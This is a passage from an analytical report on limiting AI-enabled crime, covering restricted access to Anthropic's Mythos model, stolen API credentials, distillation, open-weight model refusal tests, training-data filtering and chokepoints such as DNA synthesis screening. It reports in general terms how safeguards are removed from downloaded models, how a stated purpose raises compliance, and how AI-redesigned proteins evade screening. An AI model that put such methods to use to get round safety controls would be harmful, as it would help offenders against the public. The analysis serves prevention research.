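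In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding details, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps intruders, but this also means that outsiders can't check the most impressive totals. The number of flaws found also doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, since intruders might never have found or used most of them.

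Restricting the model also gave Anthropic considerable power over who gets protected. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools, but about 200 organizations had been offered them after the June expansion. The selection was sensible, because a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it, but the great majority of defenders still had to rely on others for protection.

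The evidence on whether the restriction held is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch, though apparently not to attack anyone. Later, a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. He failed, according to Anthropic, though he obtained working credentials for ordinary models.

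A company can also withdraw a model it hosts. Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic suspended Glasswing partners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. The US government had ordered the suspension. Defenders lost their tools overnight, which is a drawback of depending on someone else's permission. But no one could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

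### What Anthropic's misuse cases can show

In September 2026 Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fell into seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is a normal technique when the owner permits it. The offenders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, of unauthorized distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

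These cases are not enough evidence to conclude that access limits kept offenders away from the strongest models. Anthropic selected them as its most notable and novel, so they aren't a representative sample of all misuse. They also include only offenders the company caught, and someone skilled enough to pass vetting may also be good at looking legitimate afterward.

Limited exposure is another problem. Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of the nine months, and only a small group had access to Mythos. If 200 organizations each had 25 users, and one user in 10,000 were an offender, the expected number of offenders among those 5,000 users would be only 0.5 even if vetting stopped nobody. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that vetting works. To judge the effect of access limits, outsiders would need misuse rates for each model and tier, and an estimate of how much misuse the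 company misses.

Fable's absence also has little to do with access controls. Anyone could pay for Fable 5, so if offenders avoided it, its filters are a more likely reason. Or they may not have needed it, since the cheaper models already worked well enough.

Researchers seldom learn why a blocked offender moved to another target, but one case gives direct evidence. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Strong safeguards protected Fable, but the offender carried on with other models. This is only one case, and Anthropic is praising its own safeguards.

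The cases are better evidence of what offenders can do without the strongest models. Restricting Mythos did not protect the victims of two such offenders. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations, and breached at least 14. A group linked to Russian intelligence automated much of its spying on more than 20 organizations.

### Stolen and resold accounts

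The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on access credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers. There is now a market in such credentials. Thieves collect them from infected computers and from companies that expose them by accident, brokers sell them, and resellers rotate through a stock of them to offer cheap access to AI models. A stolen credential lets an offender use a model at the owner's expense and makes his activity look like the owner's.

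This trade undermines identity checks in particular. A check at sign-up verifies who opened the account, but not who is using it six months later. The physical keys that OpenAI now requires of individual Daybreak members address this weakness, because a thief who copies a password still doesn't have the key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members must also pass a government ID check, which ties the account to a specific person.

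AI companies have the same trouble banning resellers that police had with booters. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against all of its accounts together. This is reasonable because an organization is much harder to replace than an account.

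Some sellers in this market also cheat their customers. One group sold discounted access to Claude, but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' credentials. Fear of fraud probably deters casual buyers more than established criminals, who know which sellers to trust.

Large-scale copying may also improve open-weight models. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying publish such models, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba and 23 million linked to Moonshot between May and July 2026. If the copied answers improve models that anyone can download, better account controls would slow that improvement as well as stop individual offenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, and its figures don't show how much the copying contributed to any particular model.

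### How good the substitute is

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. The gap depends on the task and can be as short as two months for routine work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in late January 2026. Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured security tasks against two closed models released the previous November and December, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

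The gap is longer for complete attacks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack of 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had already completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, so Kimi K3 is more than three months behind on such attacks. Both results are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s late-2025 estimate of a gap of less than a year.

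To serve as a substitute, an open-weight model must also comply with harmful requests. Counter-terrorism researchers tested this in July 2026 by putting terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and grading nearly 2,500 answers.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Answers that fully refused | 57% |
| Answers that gave a warning, then the content | 15% |
| Answers with real help beyond an ordinary web search | About a third |
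| Requests about explosives that models refused | About 80% |
| Requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations that models met | About two-thirds |

People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Two altered models in the test complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The other 25 refused about 61 percent, assuming every model received the same number of requests.

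Unmodified open-weight models weren't consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The researchers asked each question only once, even when a model refused, so a persistent user would probably get more help than these figures suggest. But they graded only the models' text and didn't test whether anyone could use it to carry out an attack.

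The test also strengthens the case for checking identities. Models complied with 17 to 42 percent of requests, depending on the purpose the user stated. They could not confirm that purpose, whereas a vetting program at least requires evidence.

### Whether restriction is still worth it

Uren argues that the debate over restricting Mythos is already out of date. He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker had little skill and was so careless that investigators found his full name and résumé on a server he was using. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren believes that the same man could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own computer. He concludes that governments should focus on securing systems, because they can't keep dangerous models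 from people who would misuse them.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary hacking. The offender didn't need the best model, and much of the intrusion in Anthropic's report also relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. But the offender's attacks used closed models, so the claim that an open-weight model would have worked equally well is Uren's judgment. Uren also concedes that open-weight models can't yet run fully automated campaigns for people who simply ask, and that they mainly speed up experts' work.

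Criminals' behavior gives some reason to doubt that open-weight models were as good as Claude in mid-2026. They stole, bought and resold access to Claude when they could have downloaded other models for free. This evidence is biased, because Anthropic sees only the people who come to Claude, not those who are content with an open-weight model. Stolen access may also be more convenient than running a model oneself. Still, the market in stolen credentials suggests that buyers saw some advantage in them.

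The opposing view is that restricting a model still prevents some harm when offenders switch to a worse one. Suppose a restricted model would make an intruder 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the best open-weight model. Restriction then prevents a third of successes even if every blocked offender switches, and more if some give up. As open-weight models catch up, the ratio falls toward 1 and this benefit disappears. Members of the forums in the Cambridge study found offline models slower and much less useful, which suggests the ratio was above 1 for them.

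Running costs matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can handle, so most offenders would have to rent it from a hosting company. The host can act as a place manager by checking its customers and refusing to run altered versions. Hosts in other countries may not do this, and one that sold access to an altered frontier model to anyone with an account would remove much of this advantage. Smaller models already run on private computers, which have no place manager.

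Delaying attackers' access to a capable model also gives defenders time to fix flaws. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Counted from the April announcement, that would give defenders 8 to 14 months. A temporary restriction can have a lasting benefit because flaws fixed during that time stay fixed, but any that remain when a comparable open-weight model appears will be as dangerous as before.

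Much of the disagreement arises because people have different offenses in mind. Uren's argument is close to decisive for bulk fraud, because open-weight models already write good enough messages. It is also strong for common intrusions. Restricting access makes more sense for finding new flaws and carrying out long attacks, where open-weight models are further behind and defenders can use the delay.

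The case for restricting access to capable models is strongest for misuse involving pathogens. One successful attack might kill many people, so even a few months in which offenders lack a capable substitute could matter. Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Offenders would still have published science and weaker models, so the delay protects people only to the extent that offenders would have needed the better model to succeed.

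Offenders who make sexual images need an image tool that works, and older ones may be good enough, so the comparison between leading language models is mostly irrelevant to them. A student is also more likely to use someone else's app than to set up a model himself. Identity checks by the app's operator might deter him, but an operator who profits from the abuse has little reason to introduce them.

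Restriction also has to be weighed against the benefits of open-weight models. Companies and governments choose them to save money, keep data private and avoid depending on a foreign supplier. They are also the natural choice for defenders who have been turned away by the vetting programs or work outside the regions those programs cover. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes releasing models in tiers instead of making them simply open or closed, with full openness only when there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks. This is a sensible rule for a single developer or country, but developers elsewhere can ignore it, in which case one company's caution helps only until a less cautious developer catches up.

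### Filtering the training data

Developers of open-weight models can't check who uses them, so they need a defense built into the model. GovAI lists training-data filtering among current safeguards. Before training, the developer removes documents that would teach the model dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more harmful. If filtering works, an offender who removes the model's refusals can get less of this material from it.

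In situational prevention terms, filtering the training data changes the tool itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone guarding the tool. It also doesn't affect users' anonymity or require records of what they do. The drawback is that it limits legitimate researchers, since a model that never learned advanced virology can't help a vaccine developer with it. A company could reduce this problem by releasing a filtered model and keeping a fuller one on its own servers for vetted scientists.

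Filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for, because an offender who has the missing documents can supply them to the model or train it on them. A strong model may also work out some of what the developer removed. Anthropic's research on distillation supports this possibility. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The developer also has to filter before training, so it can't add the protection to copies that people already have.

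Filtering training data works best against deliberately made pathogens, because the most dangerous knowledge is fairly specialized and most users never need it. Developers of image models could leave sexual material out of the training data, which would make fake nudes harder to produce but wouldn't affect models already in circulation. Filtering can do little against fraud, which requires only fluent and persuasive writing. It is also poorly suited to preventing intrusion, because a model must be able to recognize software flaws to help programmers fix them.

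## Controls on ingredients, DNA orders and payments

AI models cannot provide some of the things offenders need, such as chemicals, DNA and accounts that can receive stolen money. If many offenders need the same thing and few suppliers provide it, the supply is a chokepoint, and a control there reaches most of those offenders. The control affects users of closed and open-weight models equally, and it also affects people who use no AI.

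### What makes a good chokepoint

Four conditions determine how much harm a control on supplies can prevent, and at what cost:

- Need: offenders can't complete the offense without the item, or can do so only with much more work.
- Few suppliers: the authorities can check or persuade all of them, and an offender whom one turns away has few others to try.
- Poor substitutes: other materials and methods are slower, more expensive or less reliable.
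- Little burden on lawful buyers: honest customers can still get the item quickly and cheaply.

In the earlier estimate *c*(1 − *s*/*r*), having few suppliers raises *c*, the share of offenders the control stops. Poor substitutes lower *s*, the share of them who carry on by other means, and raise *r*, the advantage they lose by switching. The table gives rough judgments for the supplies discussed below.

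| Supply | Do offenders need it? | Suppliers | Substitutes | Burden on lawful buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients from factories and wholesalers | Yes | Few | Other ingredients, imported drugs | Small |
| The same ingredients from pharmacies | Mainly small producers | Tens of thousands of shops | Imported drugs | Moderate |
| Synthetic DNA | Often | More than 700 | Benchtop machines, other laboratory methods | Small if few orders are wrongly flagged |
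| Card payments to illegal sellers | Most do | Few willing banks | Cryptocurrency | Small, unless banks drop lawful businesses |
| App stores | No, but casual users rely on them | Two large ones | Websites, chat services | Small |

None of these supplies meets all four conditions. The most detailed evidence on such controls comes from research on illegal drugs, because researchers can track prices, purity and hospital admissions monthly.

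### Methamphetamine ingredients

Methamphetamine producers in the United States long relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, point out that making these chemicals requires a complex, large-scale industrial process. Drug producers therefore can't easily make their own, and only a few manufacturers can supply the chemicals.

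In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients that the country's methamphetamine producers used. Dobkin and Nicosia measured the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009).

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
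| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55% | Largely temporary |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

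Few drug enforcement efforts have had such a large effect. If hospital admissions halved and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. But the market had nearly recovered within those 18 months, and property crime didn't clearly change, which suggests that users didn't commit many fewer thefts.

Later controls applied to shoppers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing the ingredients, and in 2006 a federal law extended similar rules nationwide. Shops typically had to limit how much each customer bought, keep the medicine behind the counter and ask for identification. Many also had to record each sale.

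Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare those with restrictions to those still without them. The restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so domestic production fell by only about 25 percent. Consumption didn't measurably change. The share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive stayed about the same, as did drug arrests, and the price didn't rise. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico increased around the same time.

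Even if the retail limits did not help the drug's users, they still helped neighbors by closing some home laboratories, which are dangerous and leave toxic waste.

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for these medicines. A 2012 study by James Cunningham and colleagues found that police seizures of laboratories fell by about half in Mississippi. In Oregon, seizures were already so low that the researchers couldn't detect an effect. They counted laboratories rather than users, and experience with retail limits gives little reason to assume that consumption also fell. The laws also meant that anyone with a cold had to see a doctor to get one of these medicines.

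In the Czech Republic, where most methamphetamine producers worked on a small scale, limits on ingredients may have made matters worse. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that after the limits took effect, the market did not shrink and organized crime became more involved. Small producers who had relied on pharmacies may have lost business to groups that could smuggle ingredients in bulk.

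### Cocaine chemicals

Cocaine comes from a plant, but its producers also need industrial chemicals. In 2006 the United States began regulating one of them, sodium permanganate. Chris Delcher and colleagues found that cocaine-related hospital stays among new mothers and babies fell almost immediately afterward, according to the University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers and Babies* (2017).

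*Regulating Availability of Cocaine and Meth Ingredients Helped Reduce Drug Use* describes a second study, which linked the same regulation to a fall of 1.9 million in the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year. The hospital figures are better evidence of causation, because a sudden drop right after a new rule has fewer other explanations than a gradual decline over many years.

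This effect also faded. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes the drops in cocaine supply after US chemical controls in 1989 and 2006 as temporary. It adds that nobody is sure why these controls worked when others failed.

Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies by Cunningham's team, which linked controls on chemicals for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine to lower purity and fewer people needing treatment. But of all 37 controls that researchers had evaluated by 2023, only 14 were effective. A new control on ingredients is therefore more likely to fail than succeed, unless it meets the four conditions unusually well.

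### Why controls on large suppliers did more, and why the effects faded

Closing two companies in 1995 removed a large part of the national supply at once, while limits on each shopper removed a few packets at a time, mostly from small producers. Large producers had other sources. The closures also came without warning, whereas producers could see the retail laws spreading from state to state and had time to prepare. West Germany's sudden requirement for steering locks had a similar advantage over Britain's gradual one.

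The two results aren't directly comparable, though. The 1995 estimate comes from a nationwide change over time, while the retail estimate compares states and is less likely to include the effects of other things that happened at the same time as the law. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg also warn that very large shocks are a poor guide to ordinary enforcement, because a modest shortage may affect only the least addicted users, who cause less of the harm.

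The controls lost effect partly because they left gaps. Congress tightened the rules on methamphetamine ingredients in 1988, 1993, 1996 and 2000, and each time producers moved to sources that were still unregulated. Producers can also change the recipe. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide range of substitute ingredients among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based drugs.

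Drug markets also recover unusually well, because addicted customers provide a steady income for anyone who finds a new source. Bulk fraud recovers for a similar reason, since a new way of receiving stolen money earns far more than it costs. A person who wants to make a pathogen usually has no customers, and nobody earns a living by finding him materials. Controls on those materials might therefore stay effective longer than controls on drug ingredients did, although a state program could pay for its own supply.

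### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Researchers routinely order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes it from nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code. Concern about biosecurity dates from 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups then developed software to screen orders, which suppliers used voluntarily from the mid-2000s.

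DNA suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software can also compare the proteins the DNA would produce, which may reveal similarities that a DNA comparison misses. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that suppliers confirm that the buyer belongs to a legitimate institution and has a genuine need for the material. Suppliers should also confirm that the institution legally exists and does relevant work.

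The two checks make up for each other's weaknesses. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and the supplier can confirm this only by checking the customer. The software also flags harmless sequences that come from regulated organisms, a problem that *Beyond sequence similarity* discusses. Each false alarm takes up the supplier's staff time and delays an honest customer, so a supplier with tight margins has a reason to set its software to flag fewer orders.

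Synthetic DNA largely meets the condition that an attacker must need the controlled item, because someone who can't obtain a dangerous organism would have to build it from ordered parts. It is harder to control because so many suppliers sell it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which publicly show that they screen. Many operate in countries whose governments have never considered the issue.

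Voluntary screening also failed a practical test. Zakaria and colleagues describe a covert exercise in which researchers placed orders for a fictitious organization with no laboratory. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped the material, which was enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. They included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. A basic check on the customer should have caught such an order even if the screening software missed it.

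### The US policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It requires everyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Two publications explain how it differs from the framework it replaced: the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

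| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of screening | Suppliers vouched for themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests screening services, and the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, with 50 recommended by October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
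| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |

Approved suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its federal funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases. Violations can also lead to action under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

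The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply fully from October 2027. Wang's *US Issues New Rules for Regulating Synthetic DNA* (2026), an article in *China Science Daily* based on reporting by *Science*, quotes biosecurity experts on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but criticized the 50-nucleotide threshold because suppliers don't have to screen anything shorter. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but doesn't require them to.

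The policy's most serious weakness is that it covers only buyers who receive federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding may still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Someone who plans to make a pathogen doesn't need a federal grant, and the penalties would mean little to him anyway. The policy would affect him only if suppliers screened all their customers, which those that serve both federally funded and other buyers may do for convenience. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might also adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

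Partial screening coverage would still be useful if suppliers reported flagged orders to the police. The 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and customers, and having 90 percent recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen and that those suppliers catch a dangerous order nine times out of ten. A buyer who tried three suppliers at random would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one order filled, but a 98 percent chance of having at least one flagged, so prompt reports could expose nearly all such buyers before they had finished.

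That estimate assumes the buyer can't tell which suppliers are careless. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes this uncertainty as one of Sentinel Bio's goals. A public list of approved suppliers helps honest laboratories follow the rules, but it partly undermines this goal by showing which suppliers are missing. A law that covered every supplier would remove much of this conflict.

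Bills to extend screening, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, have support from both parties but haven't become law. They will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and aims for enactment early in the next Congress. A proposal by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier with American customers to screen. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the proposal would also establish audits and tests by people posing as attackers.

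The industry supports such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June signed by leaders of American DNA suppliers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose business to competitors that save money by not screening. The AI companies also benefit, since better control of materials relieves some of the pressure to restrict their models. These interests don't make either group wrong. Lawful buyers would notice little change if screening stayed fast and cheap.

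### Whether screening can keep up with AI

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so AI tools that redesign proteins could weaken it. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools whose developers had already updated them to address this problem. They used 5,505 sequences for proteins of concern, most of them redesigned with AI, and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. They split all the sequences into pieces of various lengths and checked whether each tool flagged at least one piece of each sequence.

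Two of the tools worked well on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides, the length at which NSTM-6 requires screening. A third missed many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

At 50 nucleotides, the tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sequences and equal error rates for both, a score of 0.5 would mean that a tool misclassified 25 percent of the sequences, and 0.8 would mean 10 percent. A supplier's choice of software therefore matters considerably, which is a good argument for having NIST test the tools.

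The results are encouraging, but the test included only dangerous sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. It therefore shows how well detection survives when the pieces are short, but not how often the tools catch redesigned sequences in general. Another reservation is that some of the study's authors work for DNA suppliers or developers of screening software, although the study reports the tools' failures openly.

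An earlier laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that design tools can't yet reliably produce proteins that still work but differ enough to escape updated screening. Wittmann and colleagues expect this limitation to offer less protection as the tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, or that considers the customer and related orders, but none is ready for use.

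Monrad and colleagues concede that screening could become less dependable than they had hoped. Screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques, and AI agents may be able to defeat some current procedures. They also know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Sentinel Bio is therefore starting a program on other chokepoints, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Contract and automated laboratories deserve particular attention because they sell the practical skill that novices lack.

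### Payment accounts

Fraudsters need a way to get paid, and they used to depend on a small number of banks for this. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the businesses behind spam email by buying the medicines, fake luxury goods and software that the messages advertised. Three banks handled the card payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The sellers could replace a blocked web address cheaply and quickly, but few banks were willing to take them as customers.

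*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes what happened when brand owners and card networks began to act on this. Complaints led banks to close sellers' accounts, and some sellers of pirated software could no longer take cards at all. Others looked for new banks and screened their customers to keep out undercover buyers. The screening also turned away genuine customers, so the pressure hurt even the sellers that survived.

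These shops had willing customers, who mostly paid by card and could dispute a charge. By contrast, a scammer who poses as a bank employee persuades victims to transfer money to an account that an accomplice controls. Such accounts still seem to be scarce. Florêncio and Herley, in *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), argued that thieves hold far more stolen passwords than they can use, because they lack people to receive and forward the money. If so, closing one receiving account prevents more fraud than protecting one password. Banks are best placed to find these accounts, especially where the law makes them repay victims.

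Cryptocurrency has since given fraudsters another way to move money, though it has its own chokepoints. Huione Guarantee, a market on the messaging service Telegram, connected online scammers with money launderers and handled more than $27 billion in cryptocurrency, according to the tracing company Elliptic. Telegram banned it in May 2025. Within weeks, much of the trade had moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar Telegram market partly owned by Huione. The launderers had little trouble starting again because the ban removed only one market and they could still meet customers on Telegram.

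Action against hosting firms has had similar results. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled networks of infected computers that sent spam. By most estimates, spam worldwide fell by more than half overnight, then returned to its old level after about four months. As with methamphetamine, the drop was large and sudden because supply was concentrated, but it didn't last because the trade was profitable enough for people to find new suppliers.

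### Apps that undress people in photographs

Sellers of fake nudes depend on ordinary companies for payments, hosting and customers. In July 2025, the publication Indicator examined 85 websites that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36 million a year. Sixty-two of them used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account. A few companies could therefore have made most of these sites slower, less convenient or harder to find.

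The two main app stores have acted mostly after outsiders complained. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures. Apple removed 28 apps after the group and reporters contacted it, and Google suspended several. People had downloaded the apps about 705 million times, but this figure overstates the abuse because some were general image editors used mostly for other purposes. Both companies already had rules against such apps but failed to enforce them.

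Removing an app from a store may deter some casual users, although anyone can still visit a website instead. Casual users feel safer installing a tool from a store and can pay there easily, whereas an unfamiliar website asks for their card details. No one appears to have measured how many users give up after a removal.

Pressure from payment companies can change what a large site allows. In May 2025, after such pressure, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had recently counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Users who had saved copies could upload them elsewhere, though a casual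 user would have had more trouble finding them on Hugging Face.

The same month as Civitai's ban, MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, closed for good. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn and that they had lost data. The site stayed closed longer than most booters do, probably because its value lay in a large collection and an established community that its operators couldn't quickly rebuild. The operators of an app that only passes photographs to an image model have much less to rebuild and can return under another name.

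Payment companies can also block too much. In July 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including legal ones that involved no real person. Card networks have little reason to defend small sellers that bring in little revenue and many complaints. A narrow rule against tools that digitally undress real people would avoid most of this harm.

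## Protecting the targets

Target hardening, unlike a block on a model, works whether or not the offender used AI. For example, a bank that won't move money based on a phone call alone stops both cloned voices and human impostors. But hardening protects only the targets that have it, and offenders may turn to others.

Ife and colleagues treat passwords, encryption and firewalls as the digital counterparts of fences and locks. Physical hardening has a long record. Clarke cites substantial falls in robbery after post offices, convenience stores and banks strengthened their premises, but the best measurements of its effect come from cars.

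### Car immobilizers

An electronic immobilizer keeps a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right code. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Because the rule depended on a car's build date and not on its appeal to thieves, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) could treat it as a natural experiment. For 24 models sold in the Netherlands, the study compared 1995–2008 thefts of cars built before and after the device became standard, adjusting for the model, the car's age and the calendar year.

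Van Ours and Vollaard calculated that cars with the device had a 72 percent lower risk of theft. Thieves partly made up for this by taking more of the older cars without it, whose risk rose by about 26 percent, so the net fall was 46 percent. These figures come from a model of the logarithm of the theft rate, and reading them directly as percentages overstates the falls. The exact falls are 51 percent for cars with the device and 37 percent overall. The final version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), put the net fall at 40 percent. It also estimated that preventing one theft took 34 devices at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros. Most of the estimates that van Ours and Vollaard cite put the cost of a car theft to society at 5,000 euros or more.

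The device worked about twice as well on cheap cars as on the rest, and its measured effect on the most expensive group was too small to distinguish from zero. Cheap cars attract joyriders and people who need a ride home, while professionals prefer expensive cars and will steal the key or tow the car away. The average protection still lasted about ten years, until thieves found an electronic way around the device.

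Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, found a larger effect in the United States. General Motors began fitting immobilizers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986. Farrell compared these models with similar American models without immobilizers, using 141,385 thefts of new cars from 1983 to 1995. Annual thefts per 1,000 cars fell 78 percent in the GM models, from 9.5 to 2.1, and from 4.5 to 4.3 in the others. Chance probably explains little of the fall in the GM models. Unusually high theft rates, like those of the models GM chose, tend to fall somewhat by themselves, but the GM rate had been high for six years in a row before it dropped.

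Farrell goes further and credits immobilizers with the whole 80 percent decline in American car theft between 1990 and 2020. This is harder to accept, because van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had immobilizers by 2010. Farrell answers that manufacturers first protected the models that thieves liked best, so a third of the cars could account for far more than a third of the thefts. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, the British Home Office more cautiously attributed 25 to 50 percent of its own country's fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013 to immobilizers.

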